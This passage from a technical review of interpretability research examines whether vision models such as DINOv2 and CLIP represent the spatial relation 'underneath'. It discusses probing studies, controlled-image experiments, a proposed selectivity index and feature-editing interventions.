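*Sophon* (2026) reports that linear probes on frozen activations from the large versions of DINOv2 and SigLIP classified direction in computer-generated scenes with about 85 per cent accuracy, and that CLIP reached the same level. CLIP had come last in most of the comparisons in SpaRRTa's rendered scenes, so how far it trails DINOv2 evidently depends on the scenes and the probe. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the vision encoder supplies the main signal about how objects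 are ordered and the language model forms a secondary one.

### Newer models and what their answers depend on

Recent models have largely solved the original test. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 92.7 to 98.1 per cent on the test's on/under photographs for three models with two to seven billion parameters. In the comparison by Li, Du and colleagues, the larger Qwen3.6 model answered 99.4 per cent of the four-choice questions correctly in chat.

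High accuracy on What'sUp doesn't show that a model compares two objects. The table stays in place while the mug moves, so a mug under the table is always lower in the frame than the same mug on top. It is also more likely to be in shade or behind a table leg. What'sUp rules out guesses based on which objects are present, but an object's position in the image and its surroundings still correlate with the relation.

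Cui and colleagues separated some of these cues by changing the vision transformer's position codes without changing the pixels. They reversed the codes vertically, so that the top row of patches carried the code for the bottom row and vice versa. This changed 78 to 84 per cent of the on/under answers for photographs that a model had answered correctly both upright and after a real vertical flip. Scrambling the rows changed far fewer. The answers therefore depend heavily on where patches lie in the frame. This would happen if the model compared the heights of the two objects, but also if it used only the height of the mug.

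They then did the reverse, flipping the pixels while restoring the original position codes. This changed 18 to 37 per cent of the on/under answers to those the model had given for a fully flipped image, compared with 0 to 5 per cent of the left/right answers in the sideways version. Cui and colleagues suggest that visible signs of support may contribute. An upside-down mug looks wrong in a way a mirrored one doesn't. The analysis can't isolate the effect of these signs, because it covered only 68 to 105 on/under questions per model and flipping the image also changed the order in which the language model received the rows.

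A simpler check is to replace the image with a blank one. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether one object was above or below another in more complex scenes. It was right 58.5 per cent of the time with the image and 59.6 per cent with a grey rectangle in its place. It recognised almost every case of "above" but only about 40 per cent of the cases of "below". But a linear probe on the language model's activations predicted the correct answer 94.1 per cent of the time.

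Liao and colleagues conclude that the probe detects the model's tendency to answer "above". A fixed tendency can't explain the figure, because no constant answer would be correct more than 69 per cent of the time, which is how often "below" was correct. The probe must have used something that varies between questions, such as the names of the objects or the image itself. Training it on activations from grey images would show which. In either case, their main point holds that the model's answers to these questions did not depend on what the image showed.

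### Testing one feature: strawberries

All of these experiments test whole models or whole-image vectors, but the same approach works for a single feature. Jensen (2026) showed this in the blog post *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, using two features that both seemed to mean "strawberry". They came from an SAE with 12,288 features, trained on the class tokens of a small DINOv3. Jensen generated images to match each feature's direction. The images showed one large strawberry for feature 1511 and many small ones for feature 2314. This difference had several possible explanations. For example, feature 2314 might respond to the number of strawberries or to their size.

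Jensen therefore changed one property at a time:

- Shrinking a single strawberry weakened feature 1511 and strengthened feature 2314, until the fruit was only about 30 pixels across.
- Adding strawberries of a fixed size, 125 pixels, also weakened feature 1511 and strengthened feature 2314.
- Replacing a large whole strawberry with a large sliced one lowered feature 1511 from 0.511 to 0.067, and feature 2314 only from 0.218 to 0.160.

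Jensen concludes that feature 1511 represents a single, large, whole strawberry, and feature 2314 represents many small strawberries, whole or sliced. The sliced fruit shows that the label "strawberry" is too broad for feature 1511.

The conclusion about wholeness is less secure than the one about size. Size changed within one picture, but the sliced strawberry came from a close-up that may also have differed in colour, outline and lighting. Feature 1511 might respond to the seeded skin or the green top, and slicing can hide both. Jensen also varied the properties separately, so the results don't cover combinations such as many large sliced strawberries. Testing an "underneath" feature requires a stricter version of this test, because all four readings of it could be partly true at once.

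### A full test for an "underneath" feature

The simplest way to separate the relation from the position of the lower object is to leave that object in place and move the other one. Suppose a mug hangs on a plain wall in the upper half of the picture. One image has a shelf above the mug, another has the same shelf below it, and a third has no shelf. If the shelf is always at least one patch away, the mug's patches contain the same pixels at the same place in all three images, so any difference in a feature's coefficient on those patches has to come from the rest of the image.

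A fourth image puts the shelf higher than the mug but well to one side, so that the mug is lower than the shelf but not under it. The experimenter then repeats all four with other things changed:

1. Move the whole arrangement to the lower half of the frame.
2. Replace the mug with a dog or a boat, and the shelf with a bench or a bridge.
3. Add a floor and a shadow, or leave them out.
4. Turn the arrangement upside down without moving it to another part of the frame.

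With three kinds of lower object and three kinds of reference object, this makes $4 \times 2 \times 9 \times 2 \times 2 = 288$ combinations. Showing each combination on 20 backgrounds would give 5,760 images. In each image, the experimenter would record the feature's coefficient on the mug's rim and base, and on the wall just above and below the mug.

The four interpretations of the feature predict different results. In this table, the arrangement is in the upper half of the frame, with no floor or shadow, unless the row is marked otherwise.

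| Patch and image | Image position | Part position | Surroundings | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim, shelf above the mug | No | No | No | Yes |
| Rim, shelf above but to one side | No | No | No | No |
| Rim, shelf below the mug | No | No | No | No |
| Rim, no shelf | No | No | No | No |
| Rim, shelf above, all moved to the lower half | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Base, no shelf | No | Yes | No | No |
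| Wall just below the mug, with a shadow on it | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bare wall in the lower half | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rim, shelf above, all turned upside down | No | Depends | No | Depends |

Turning the arrangement upside down puts the shelf below the mug and makes the rim the mug's lowest part. Like the car on its roof, this separates the two versions of the part-position reading, because only a feature for what is lowest in the picture fires on the rim. A relational feature should stop firing if it follows the picture's up and down, but it might keep firing if the model detects that the scene is upside down. Cui and colleagues found that a real vertical flip left 28 to 50 per cent of on/under answers unchanged, so this row is better for distinguishing two versions of a reading than for choosing between readings.

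Removing the mug provides a control. If the feature fires on the wall under the shelf with or without the mug, it marks the space underneath, which depends on the shelf but isn't a relation between two objects. A second control is to measure the feature on a patch of wall far from both objects. If its coefficient there changes along with its coefficient on the mug when the shelf moves, the feature is probably picking up information about the whole image.

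To summarise the results for one pair of objects at one height, let $u$ be the average coefficient on the rim with the reference object directly above, and let $c$ be the largest of the averages for the other three arrangements. A simple index of relational selectivity is

$$R = \frac{u - c}{u + c}$$

with $R = 0$ if the feature doesn't fire at all. Because coefficients can't be negative, $R$ lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 for a feature that fires only when the object is under something, and 0 for one that depends only on image position, part position or surroundings. It is also 0 for a feature that fires whenever a second object is present, wherever it is, since $c$ is then as large as $u$. With noisy measurements, taking the largest of three averages pushes the index slightly down, so errors of this kind make a feature look less relational than it is.

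The coefficients in the next table are invented to show how the index works. They don't come from any model.

| Objects | Height in frame | Reference above | Above, to one side | Below | Absent | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, shelf | High | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Mug, shelf | Low | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Dog, bench | High | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Dog, bench | Low | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
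| Boat, bridge | High | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
| Boat, bridge | Low | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

The average of $R$ is 0.20. Moving the arrangement down adds 0.3 in every case, so this imaginary feature depends partly on image position. An object directly overhead adds 0.4 for mugs, less for dogs and nothing for boats. The description "fires low in the picture, and more for mugs under shelves" would fit the feature better than "underneath".

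The feature would have looked much more relational in ordinary photographs, where height and the relation tend to go together. Comparing the low images that have the reference object above with the high images that have none gives 0.64 for mugs, 0.60 for dogs and 0.43 for boats, an average of 0.56. The value for boats comes entirely from height.

$R$ can also fall when the relation's effect stays the same. In both rows for mugs, the relation adds 0.4, but $R$ falls from 0.50 to 0.29 because position raises all the coefficients in the lower half. The plain difference $u - c$ should therefore appear next to $R$. Since the claim is that a feature works for any objects, the number of object pairs matters more than the number of images; thousands of pictures of mugs and shelves can't show that the feature works for boats. If the feature is chosen because it has the highest $R$ in the dictionary,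 its score also needs the correction for searching described earlier.

### Limits of synthetic images

DINOv2 was trained on photographs. A mug pasted onto a picture of a wall differs from a photographed mug because it has sharp edges, may lack a shadow and may hang in the air. A feature that responds to real mugs under real shelves could fail to activate because the token for a pasted mug is unlike any from training. A pasted edge could also activate a feature for reasons unrelated to the relation.

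Davidson and colleagues found that image style affects accuracy in ways that are hard to predict. When they went from flat drawings to rendered scenes, the accuracy of ResNeXt networks trained with DINO fell by roughly 20 points, while that of vision transformers trained with DINO rose by 2 to 5. On some tasks, the style determined which of the two designs ranked higher.

An experimenter can check for this problem before interpreting the results. If the SAE reconstructs tokens from the synthetic images much less accurately than tokens from photographs, its coefficients on the synthetic images are unreliable. Features with a well-established meaning, such as one for mugs, should still fire on these images. The safest check is to photograph some of the arrangements, using a real shelf that moves up and down behind a fixed mug. If the photographs and the pasted images give similar values of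 $R$, the pasted images can be used to test more object pairs.

The SAE itself can also cause a low index. If only eight features can be active per token, as in the large DINOv2 dictionary, adding a shelf may activate other features on the mug's patches and push the "underneath" feature out of the top eight, even if the token contains as much of that feature's direction as before. Recording the encoder's output before the cut-off would show whether this had happened.

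The choice of scenes also limits the result. Kamath and colleagues point out that "a ball under the desk" and "a ball under the water" look very different. Images of mugs, dogs and boats with something solid overhead cover only one sense of "under", and a model may have a feature for that sense and none for the other. A high index across many object pairs would therefore justify the label "under an overhanging object", but not the broader label "underneath".

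## Evidence from interventions

A feature could pass every test with controlled images and still have no effect on what the network does. To find out whether later layers use it, an experimenter changes the feature inside the network, runs the remaining layers as usual and measures how the output changes.

### Removing, strengthening and swapping a feature

Let $a$ be a token and $d$ a feature's direction, scaled to length one. As in Sanghavi's depth experiment, subtracting the token's projection onto $d$ removes the direction, which leaves $a - (a \cdot d)\,d$. Adding a multiple, $a + \alpha d$, strengthens it. To swap the feature's value between two images, the experimenter takes the matching token $s$ from the second image and computes

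$$a_{\text{swapped}} = a + \big((s - a)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

The token now has the second image's value along $d$ and is otherwise unchanged. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a related edit that turns one concept into another. The edit changes each token in proportion to its projection onto the first concept, so tokens that contain little of that concept hardly change.

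With an SAE, the experimenter can edit the coefficient instead. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, encode a token, record the part that the SAE fails to rebuild, change one coefficient, rebuild the token and add the missing part back. Everything except the edited feature cancels out, which leaves

$$a' = a + (z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

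Setting $z'_i$ to zero therefore subtracts exactly $z_i d_i$.

Zeroing a feature's coefficient and subtracting the token's projection onto the feature's direction have different effects when features point in similar directions, as they seem to in the "underneath" cluster. Suppose a token contains a zebra-underside feature with coefficient 2 and a bird-underside feature with coefficient 1, and the cosine between them is 0.8. The token's projection onto the zebra direction is $2 + 0.8 = 2.8$. Zeroing the zebra coefficient removes only 2, so later layers could still detect the remaining 0.8. Subtracting the whole projection also removes part of the bird feature. An experiment to test whether DINOv2 uses the cluster should therefore edit all of its features together.

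### What to compare an edit with

Any large enough change to a token can alter the output, so an edit needs controls. One control is to subtract a random vector of the same length as the component the edit removed. This is fairer than removing a random direction, which hardly changes the token.

Random vectors may still do less damage than real features because most directions may have no effect on later layers. Another control is to remove other features that are equally active on the same patches. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that, in text-only language models, removing the most important spatial features lowered accuracy on orientation tasks by 29 per cent, while removing non-spatial features had a negligible effect.

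The experimenter should also measure performance on a task that doesn't depend on the feature. If removing the "underneath" features made DINOv2 worse at telling cups from bowls, the edit would probably have damaged the tokens in general.

### Editing DINOv2's features for sand and beds

Stevens, Chao and colleagues edited the mid-sized DINOv2 using an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on the eleventh of the model's twelve layers. They measured the effects with a linear head they had trained to assign each patch to an ADE20K class. When they suppressed a "sand" feature on every patch of a beach picture, the head labelled the former sand as "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for the rest of the picture barely changed. When they suppressed a "bed" feature, the head labelled the pillows "pillow" and the bedspread "table".

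In a similar edit to CLIP, suppressing "blue feathers" changed a classifier's prediction from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. The evidence for both models consists of individual examples, with no success rate over many images.

The edited DINOv2 tokens passed through only one more transformer layer before reaching the head, so the experiment mainly shows that the head depends on the "sand" direction. To test whether DINOv2 itself uses an "underneath" feature, researchers would have to edit the feature at an earlier layer, leaving enough later layers to use it.

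Stevens and colleagues also found a CLIP feature that fired on both photographs and cartoons of crashes, whereas the closest DINOv2 feature didn't respond reliably. They suggest that captions help a model group things that look different. If so, DINOv2 is less likely than CLIP to have a general feature for "underneath", but they compared only a few concepts and none was spatial.

### Same and different

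*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) is the most detailed causal study of how vision transformers represent a relation between objects. Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on two tasks. In the first, the model has to decide whether two objects in an image have the same shape and colour, with 16 possible shapes and 16 possible colours. In the second, relational match-to-sample, there are two pairs of objects, and the correct answer is "same" if both pairs match or neither does. To solve this task as intended, a model has to work out the relation within each pair and then compare the two relations.

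The table gives accuracy in per cent, where guessing would score 50. The middle column shows how the models from the first task did on realistic computer-generated scenes without further training.

| Pretraining | Two objects | Two objects, realistic scenes | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 99.3 | 93.9 | 98.3 |
| DINOv2 | 99.5 | 48.0 | 98.2 |
| MAE | 98.0 | 52.4 | 93.4 |
| Class labels | 97.5 | 53.0 | 89.3 |
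| DINO | 95.6 | 50.9 | 87.7 |
| None | 80.5 | 49.9 | 50.1 |

DINOv2 does as well as CLIP on the drawings, but what it learned there doesn't carry over to realistic scenes.

To see how the models solved the tasks, Lepori and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention goes from patches on an object to patches outside it, averaged over 1,000 images. In CLIP, attention within objects peaks at layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaks later, at layer 6 in the first task and layer 5 in the second. In the second task, attention between pairs comes next. Lepori and colleagues call the processing within objects the perceptual stage and the later processing between objects the relational stage. DINOv2 has both stages, though less distinctly. In the second task, its attention within pairs peaks at layer 8 and its attention between pairs peaks in the final layer.

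### Finding and swapping the relevant subspace

Attention patterns don't show what the tokens contain, so Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that looks for a subspace whose contents control a model's answer. If $h$ is a token from one image and $s$ its counterpart from another, the edit is

$$h' = h + R^\top M R\,(s - h)$$

$R$ rotates the activation space, and $M$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that selects some of the rotated dimensions. Training adjusts $R$ and $M$ until the swap has the intended effect on the model's answer, while the model stays fixed.

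Suppose the first image shows a red star and a blue star, so the answer is "different". The second image contains a blue object, and its answer is also "different". If the subspace holds colour, copying its contents from the blue object to the red star should change the first image's answer to "same", whereas copying the second image's answer would leave it as "different".

The swaps worked separately for colour and for shape in the early layers of both CLIP and DINOv2. When Lepori and colleagues copied from the wrong object in the second image as a control, the CLIP swaps did no better than chance. In CLIP, swaps stopped working from about layer 5, which suggests that the model had already used the objects' properties by then.

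The researchers then tested whether the comparison works for colours and shapes that the model has never seen. They wrote new vectors into the relevant subspace of both objects, using identical vectors for a "same" pair and unequal vectors for a "different" pair. Sums of two real colour or shape vectors worked well in the early layers, averages worked less well, and random vectors failed. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on memorised objects, but it doesn't work for arbitrary vectors either.

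### A direction for the relation itself

Lepori and colleagues ran a more direct test using the task with two pairs. They trained a linear probe to tell whether a pair was "same" or "different" from the tokens of its objects. They then added the probe's "different" direction to the tokens of a "same" pair and checked whether the model's final answer changed to match. The intervention worked reliably in CLIP at layer 5. It also worked very well in DINOv2, but much less well in DINO, MAE and the model pretrained on class labels. Those three models scored between 87.7 and 93.4 per cent on the task, so a network can evidently do fairly well without one such direction for all objects.

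In CLIP's deeper layers, the probe remained accurate, but adding the probe's direction soon had little effect. The objects' tokens still contained information about the relation after the model had stopped using it there.

The control for this experiment was weak because it pushed the tokens further towards the answer the model already gave. Lepori and colleagues added the "same" direction to pairs that were already "same", and the answer didn't change. Adding a random vector of equal length would have better tested whether any strong push could change the answer.

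They also trained a network from scratch on the two-pair task, with a limited set of shape and colour combinations, and it scored 50.1 per cent. They then tried two additional loss terms, one that separates colour from shape and one that encourages attention to move from single objects to pairs and then between pairs. Accuracy was at most 54.4 per cent with only one of the terms and 94.1 per cent with both. In this setting, the network had to represent the objects well and compare them in the right order to learn the relation. The same could be true of "under".

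There are two reasons not to take these results as evidence that DINOv2 has an "underneath" feature. First, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same-different relation, so the direction they found may not exist in DINOv2 as released. Second, same-different isn't a spatial relation. Swapping the two objects never changes the answer, and because the objects can lie almost anywhere, the models learn to ignore their arrangement. For "under", the answer depends on how the objects are arranged and which one is which.

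### Spatial relations in vision-language models

Experiments on spatial relations are easier in vision-language models, because the experimenter can ask a question and see whether an edit changes the answer. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, the main test images show three coloured squares in a row, and the model must name the colour of the square on a given side of another. The researchers replaced the tokens on the left and right of the image encoder's output with tokens from a second image, chosen so that the colours stayed in place and only the information about order changed.

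Exchanging the whole vertical strips that contained the squares reliably changed the answer, but exchanging only the tokens on the squares didn't. Much of the information about the order of the squares was therefore in the background, like the rabbit information in DINOv2's "Elsewhere" features. If DINOv2 stored "under" this way, editing a feature only on the cup's patches could fail even if the model used the relation.

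The researchers also replaced the encoder's output with tokens that contained no information about order. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance, because the middle layers of the language model then formed their own ordering as a backup.

In photographs, they tried to strengthen the information about order by adding the directions of position probes to every image token. This corrected 40 per cent of Gemma-3-4b's errors on left/right and above/below questions and 54 per cent of Qwen2-VL-2B's, compared with 10 and 13 per cent for random directions. On What'sUp photographs, including those for on/under, it corrected 53 to 68 per cent of errors. Scores on seven benchmarks that don't test spatial relations fell by at most 5 points.

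These figures may overstate the effect of the edit, because the researchers chose its strength separately for each image, although they report that the gains persisted when they chose it on one set of images and tested it on another. The reported accuracies after the edit, 72 and 82 per cent, also equal the original accuracies plus the corrected errors, with no deduction for answers that the edit might have spoiled. Probes for horizontal position corrected 33 per cent of errors about vertical relations, compared with 35 per cent for probes for vertical position. The researchers see this as evidence of a shared code for order, but such a small difference doesn't point to a specific direction for "under".

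In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited a later stage, the language model. They placed objects at 16 points on a grid and recorded the language model's vector for the object's name, such as "bottle". For each point, they subtracted the object's average over the grid, then averaged the result over many objects to get a vector for that location, which they call a spatial ID. Adding the ID for one side to the vector for "bottle" and subtracting the ID for the other side made the model more likely to answer that the bottle was on the first side.

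In 11 models, edits designed to reverse the answer did so for a median of 64.6 per cent of questions about photographs, compared with 29.5 per cent for noise of equal length. The effect is clear, but even noise can easily change an answer when it is strong and there are only two options. In LLaVA-1.5, edits to height also changed answers about "front" and "behind", so the model doesn't keep height separate from depth.

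Each spatial ID describes where one object is, not how it relates to another. A model could answer correctly by comparing two IDs, much as a probe can compare the heights of two patches. Kang and colleagues also found that a linear map from position codes accounts for most of the variation in the IDs, so the information they edited in the language model seems to begin as image position.

Position-code experiments by Cui and colleagues support this. For left/right questions from another benchmark, they mirrored the column codes in the image encoder without changing the pixels. On 84.3 to 93.2 per cent of questions, their three main models then gave the same answer as when the image itself was mirrored. Part of this effect is disruption, since shifting the codes by half the grid also changed most answers. But random rearrangements of the codes changed answers more often when they reversed the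 order of the two objects than when they preserved it, by 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points. Mirroring the position numbers in the language model changed at most 2.8 per cent of answers.

| Study | What the researchers edited | Where | What the edit shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* | Image tokens, in whole strips | Output of the image encoder | The model uses order stored partly in the background |
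| Kang and colleagues | Tokens for object names | Middle layers of the language model | The model uses the location of each object |
| Cui and colleagues | Position codes | Inside the image encoder | Left/right answers depend on where patches lie |

All three studies trace spatial answers to information from the image encoder. None of them isolates a feature for a relation within it.

Image generators turn a relation in the caption into a position in the image, the reverse of recognising a relation. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) identifies attention heads that pass information from relation words to image tokens. For the first object in the caption, a single head dominates. It matches the relation word to coordinates in the image grid and is active from the first step, before there is any picture. It therefore can't depend on seeing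 one object below another, and it provides little evidence about how DINOv2 might recognise "under".

### When a successful edit misleads

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that swapping a subspace can change a model's output in the expected way even if the model never uses the feature found there. The edit can instead activate a "dormant parallel pathway", a part of the network that could affect the output but normally doesn't.

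A small example shows how. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when a cup is under a table and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for every image, but later layers would respond if it changed. The output is simply the second entry. Now take the direction

$$d = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1)$$

and swap its value from an image with the cup under the table, $(1, 0)$, into one with the cup on top, $(0, 0)$. The difference between the images has a projection of $1/\sqrt{2}$ onto $d$, so the edited activation is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The output rises from 0 to 0.5. It looks as though the network uses "under", but the first entry only supplied the difference between the images, and the second, which never varies in real images, changed the output.

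Removing $d$ has the same problem. It turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0.5, -0.5)$, which also changes the output. In this example, swapping each entry separately reveals the illusion, because swapping the first has no effect on the output and the second is the same in both images.

DAS runs this risk because it searches for directions that change the output. An SAE learns directions that reconstruct activations, so it is less likely to find such a combination, though it still could by accident.

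Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits. Makelov and colleagues don't reject subspace swaps and explore what further evidence would support them. The two groups disagree about how often the problem arises and how to define it. For a new claim about "underneath", it is still sensible to check that the edited activations resemble real ones and that the effect holds on images not used to find the direction.

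A failed edit can also mislead. Removing an "underneath" feature might change nothing because similar features in the cluster have the same effect, or because later layers recompute the relation from the table's tokens. The backup that formed in the language model shows that networks can compensate in this way.

### What to measure in a model without language

DINOv2 can't answer a question about a mug and a shelf, so the experimenter has to choose another output to measure. A head that classifies each patch would work as the unrelated task but not as the main measure, because the mug's class is the same wherever the shelf is.

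A better measure is a probe for "under", trained on controlled images of many object pairs and placed several layers after the edit. If both are at the same layer, removing the probe's direction makes the probe fail by construction, as in Sanghavi's depth experiment.

The hanging mug provides a suitable swap. One image has the shelf above the mug and the other has it below, with the mug's pixels and location unchanged. The experimenter copies the "underneath" coefficients on the mug's patches from the first image into the second and calculates

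$$t = \frac{y_{\text{edited}} - y_{\text{below}}}{y_{\text{above}} - y_{\text{below}}}$$

where $y$ is the later probe's score. If the score is 0.9 with the shelf above, 0.1 with it below and 0.5 after the swap, then $t = 0.5$, so the swap has produced half of the difference between the two images. A feature for image position, part position or nearby ground would have the same coefficient in both images, so swapping it would change nothing. A feature that merely registers the shelf's height could still pass, so the test also needs the image with the shelf higher than the mug but off to one side.

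Even a high $t$ shows only that the feature affects information that a probe can read. To test whether DINOv2 itself uses the feature, the experimenter could measure the outputs from its training. For example, one could hide a patch below a parked aeroplane, set the "underneath" features to zero on the visible patches, and compare the predicted prototype probabilities before and after, $p$ and $p'$:

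$$\text{Change} = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

If the model uses the features to predict what lies beneath things, the change should be larger for masked patches below the aeroplane than for those above it. It should also be larger than the change from intervening on equally active control features. This test needs a version of DINOv2 that learned to fill in masked patches, and the mid-sized model may not have. For that model, the test could measure the change in the image-level output instead, though this output may depend little on how objects are arranged.

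A depth head would help to identify whether the features have a simpler function than representing "under". If removing the features made depth predictions worse but did not affect the "under" probe, the features would be more likely to represent shadows or contact with the ground.

Fel and colleagues describe the "underneath" cluster based on where its features fire, and none of the intervention studies above edited those features. The closest experiment, on sand and beds, used a different dictionary and a head with no label for "under".
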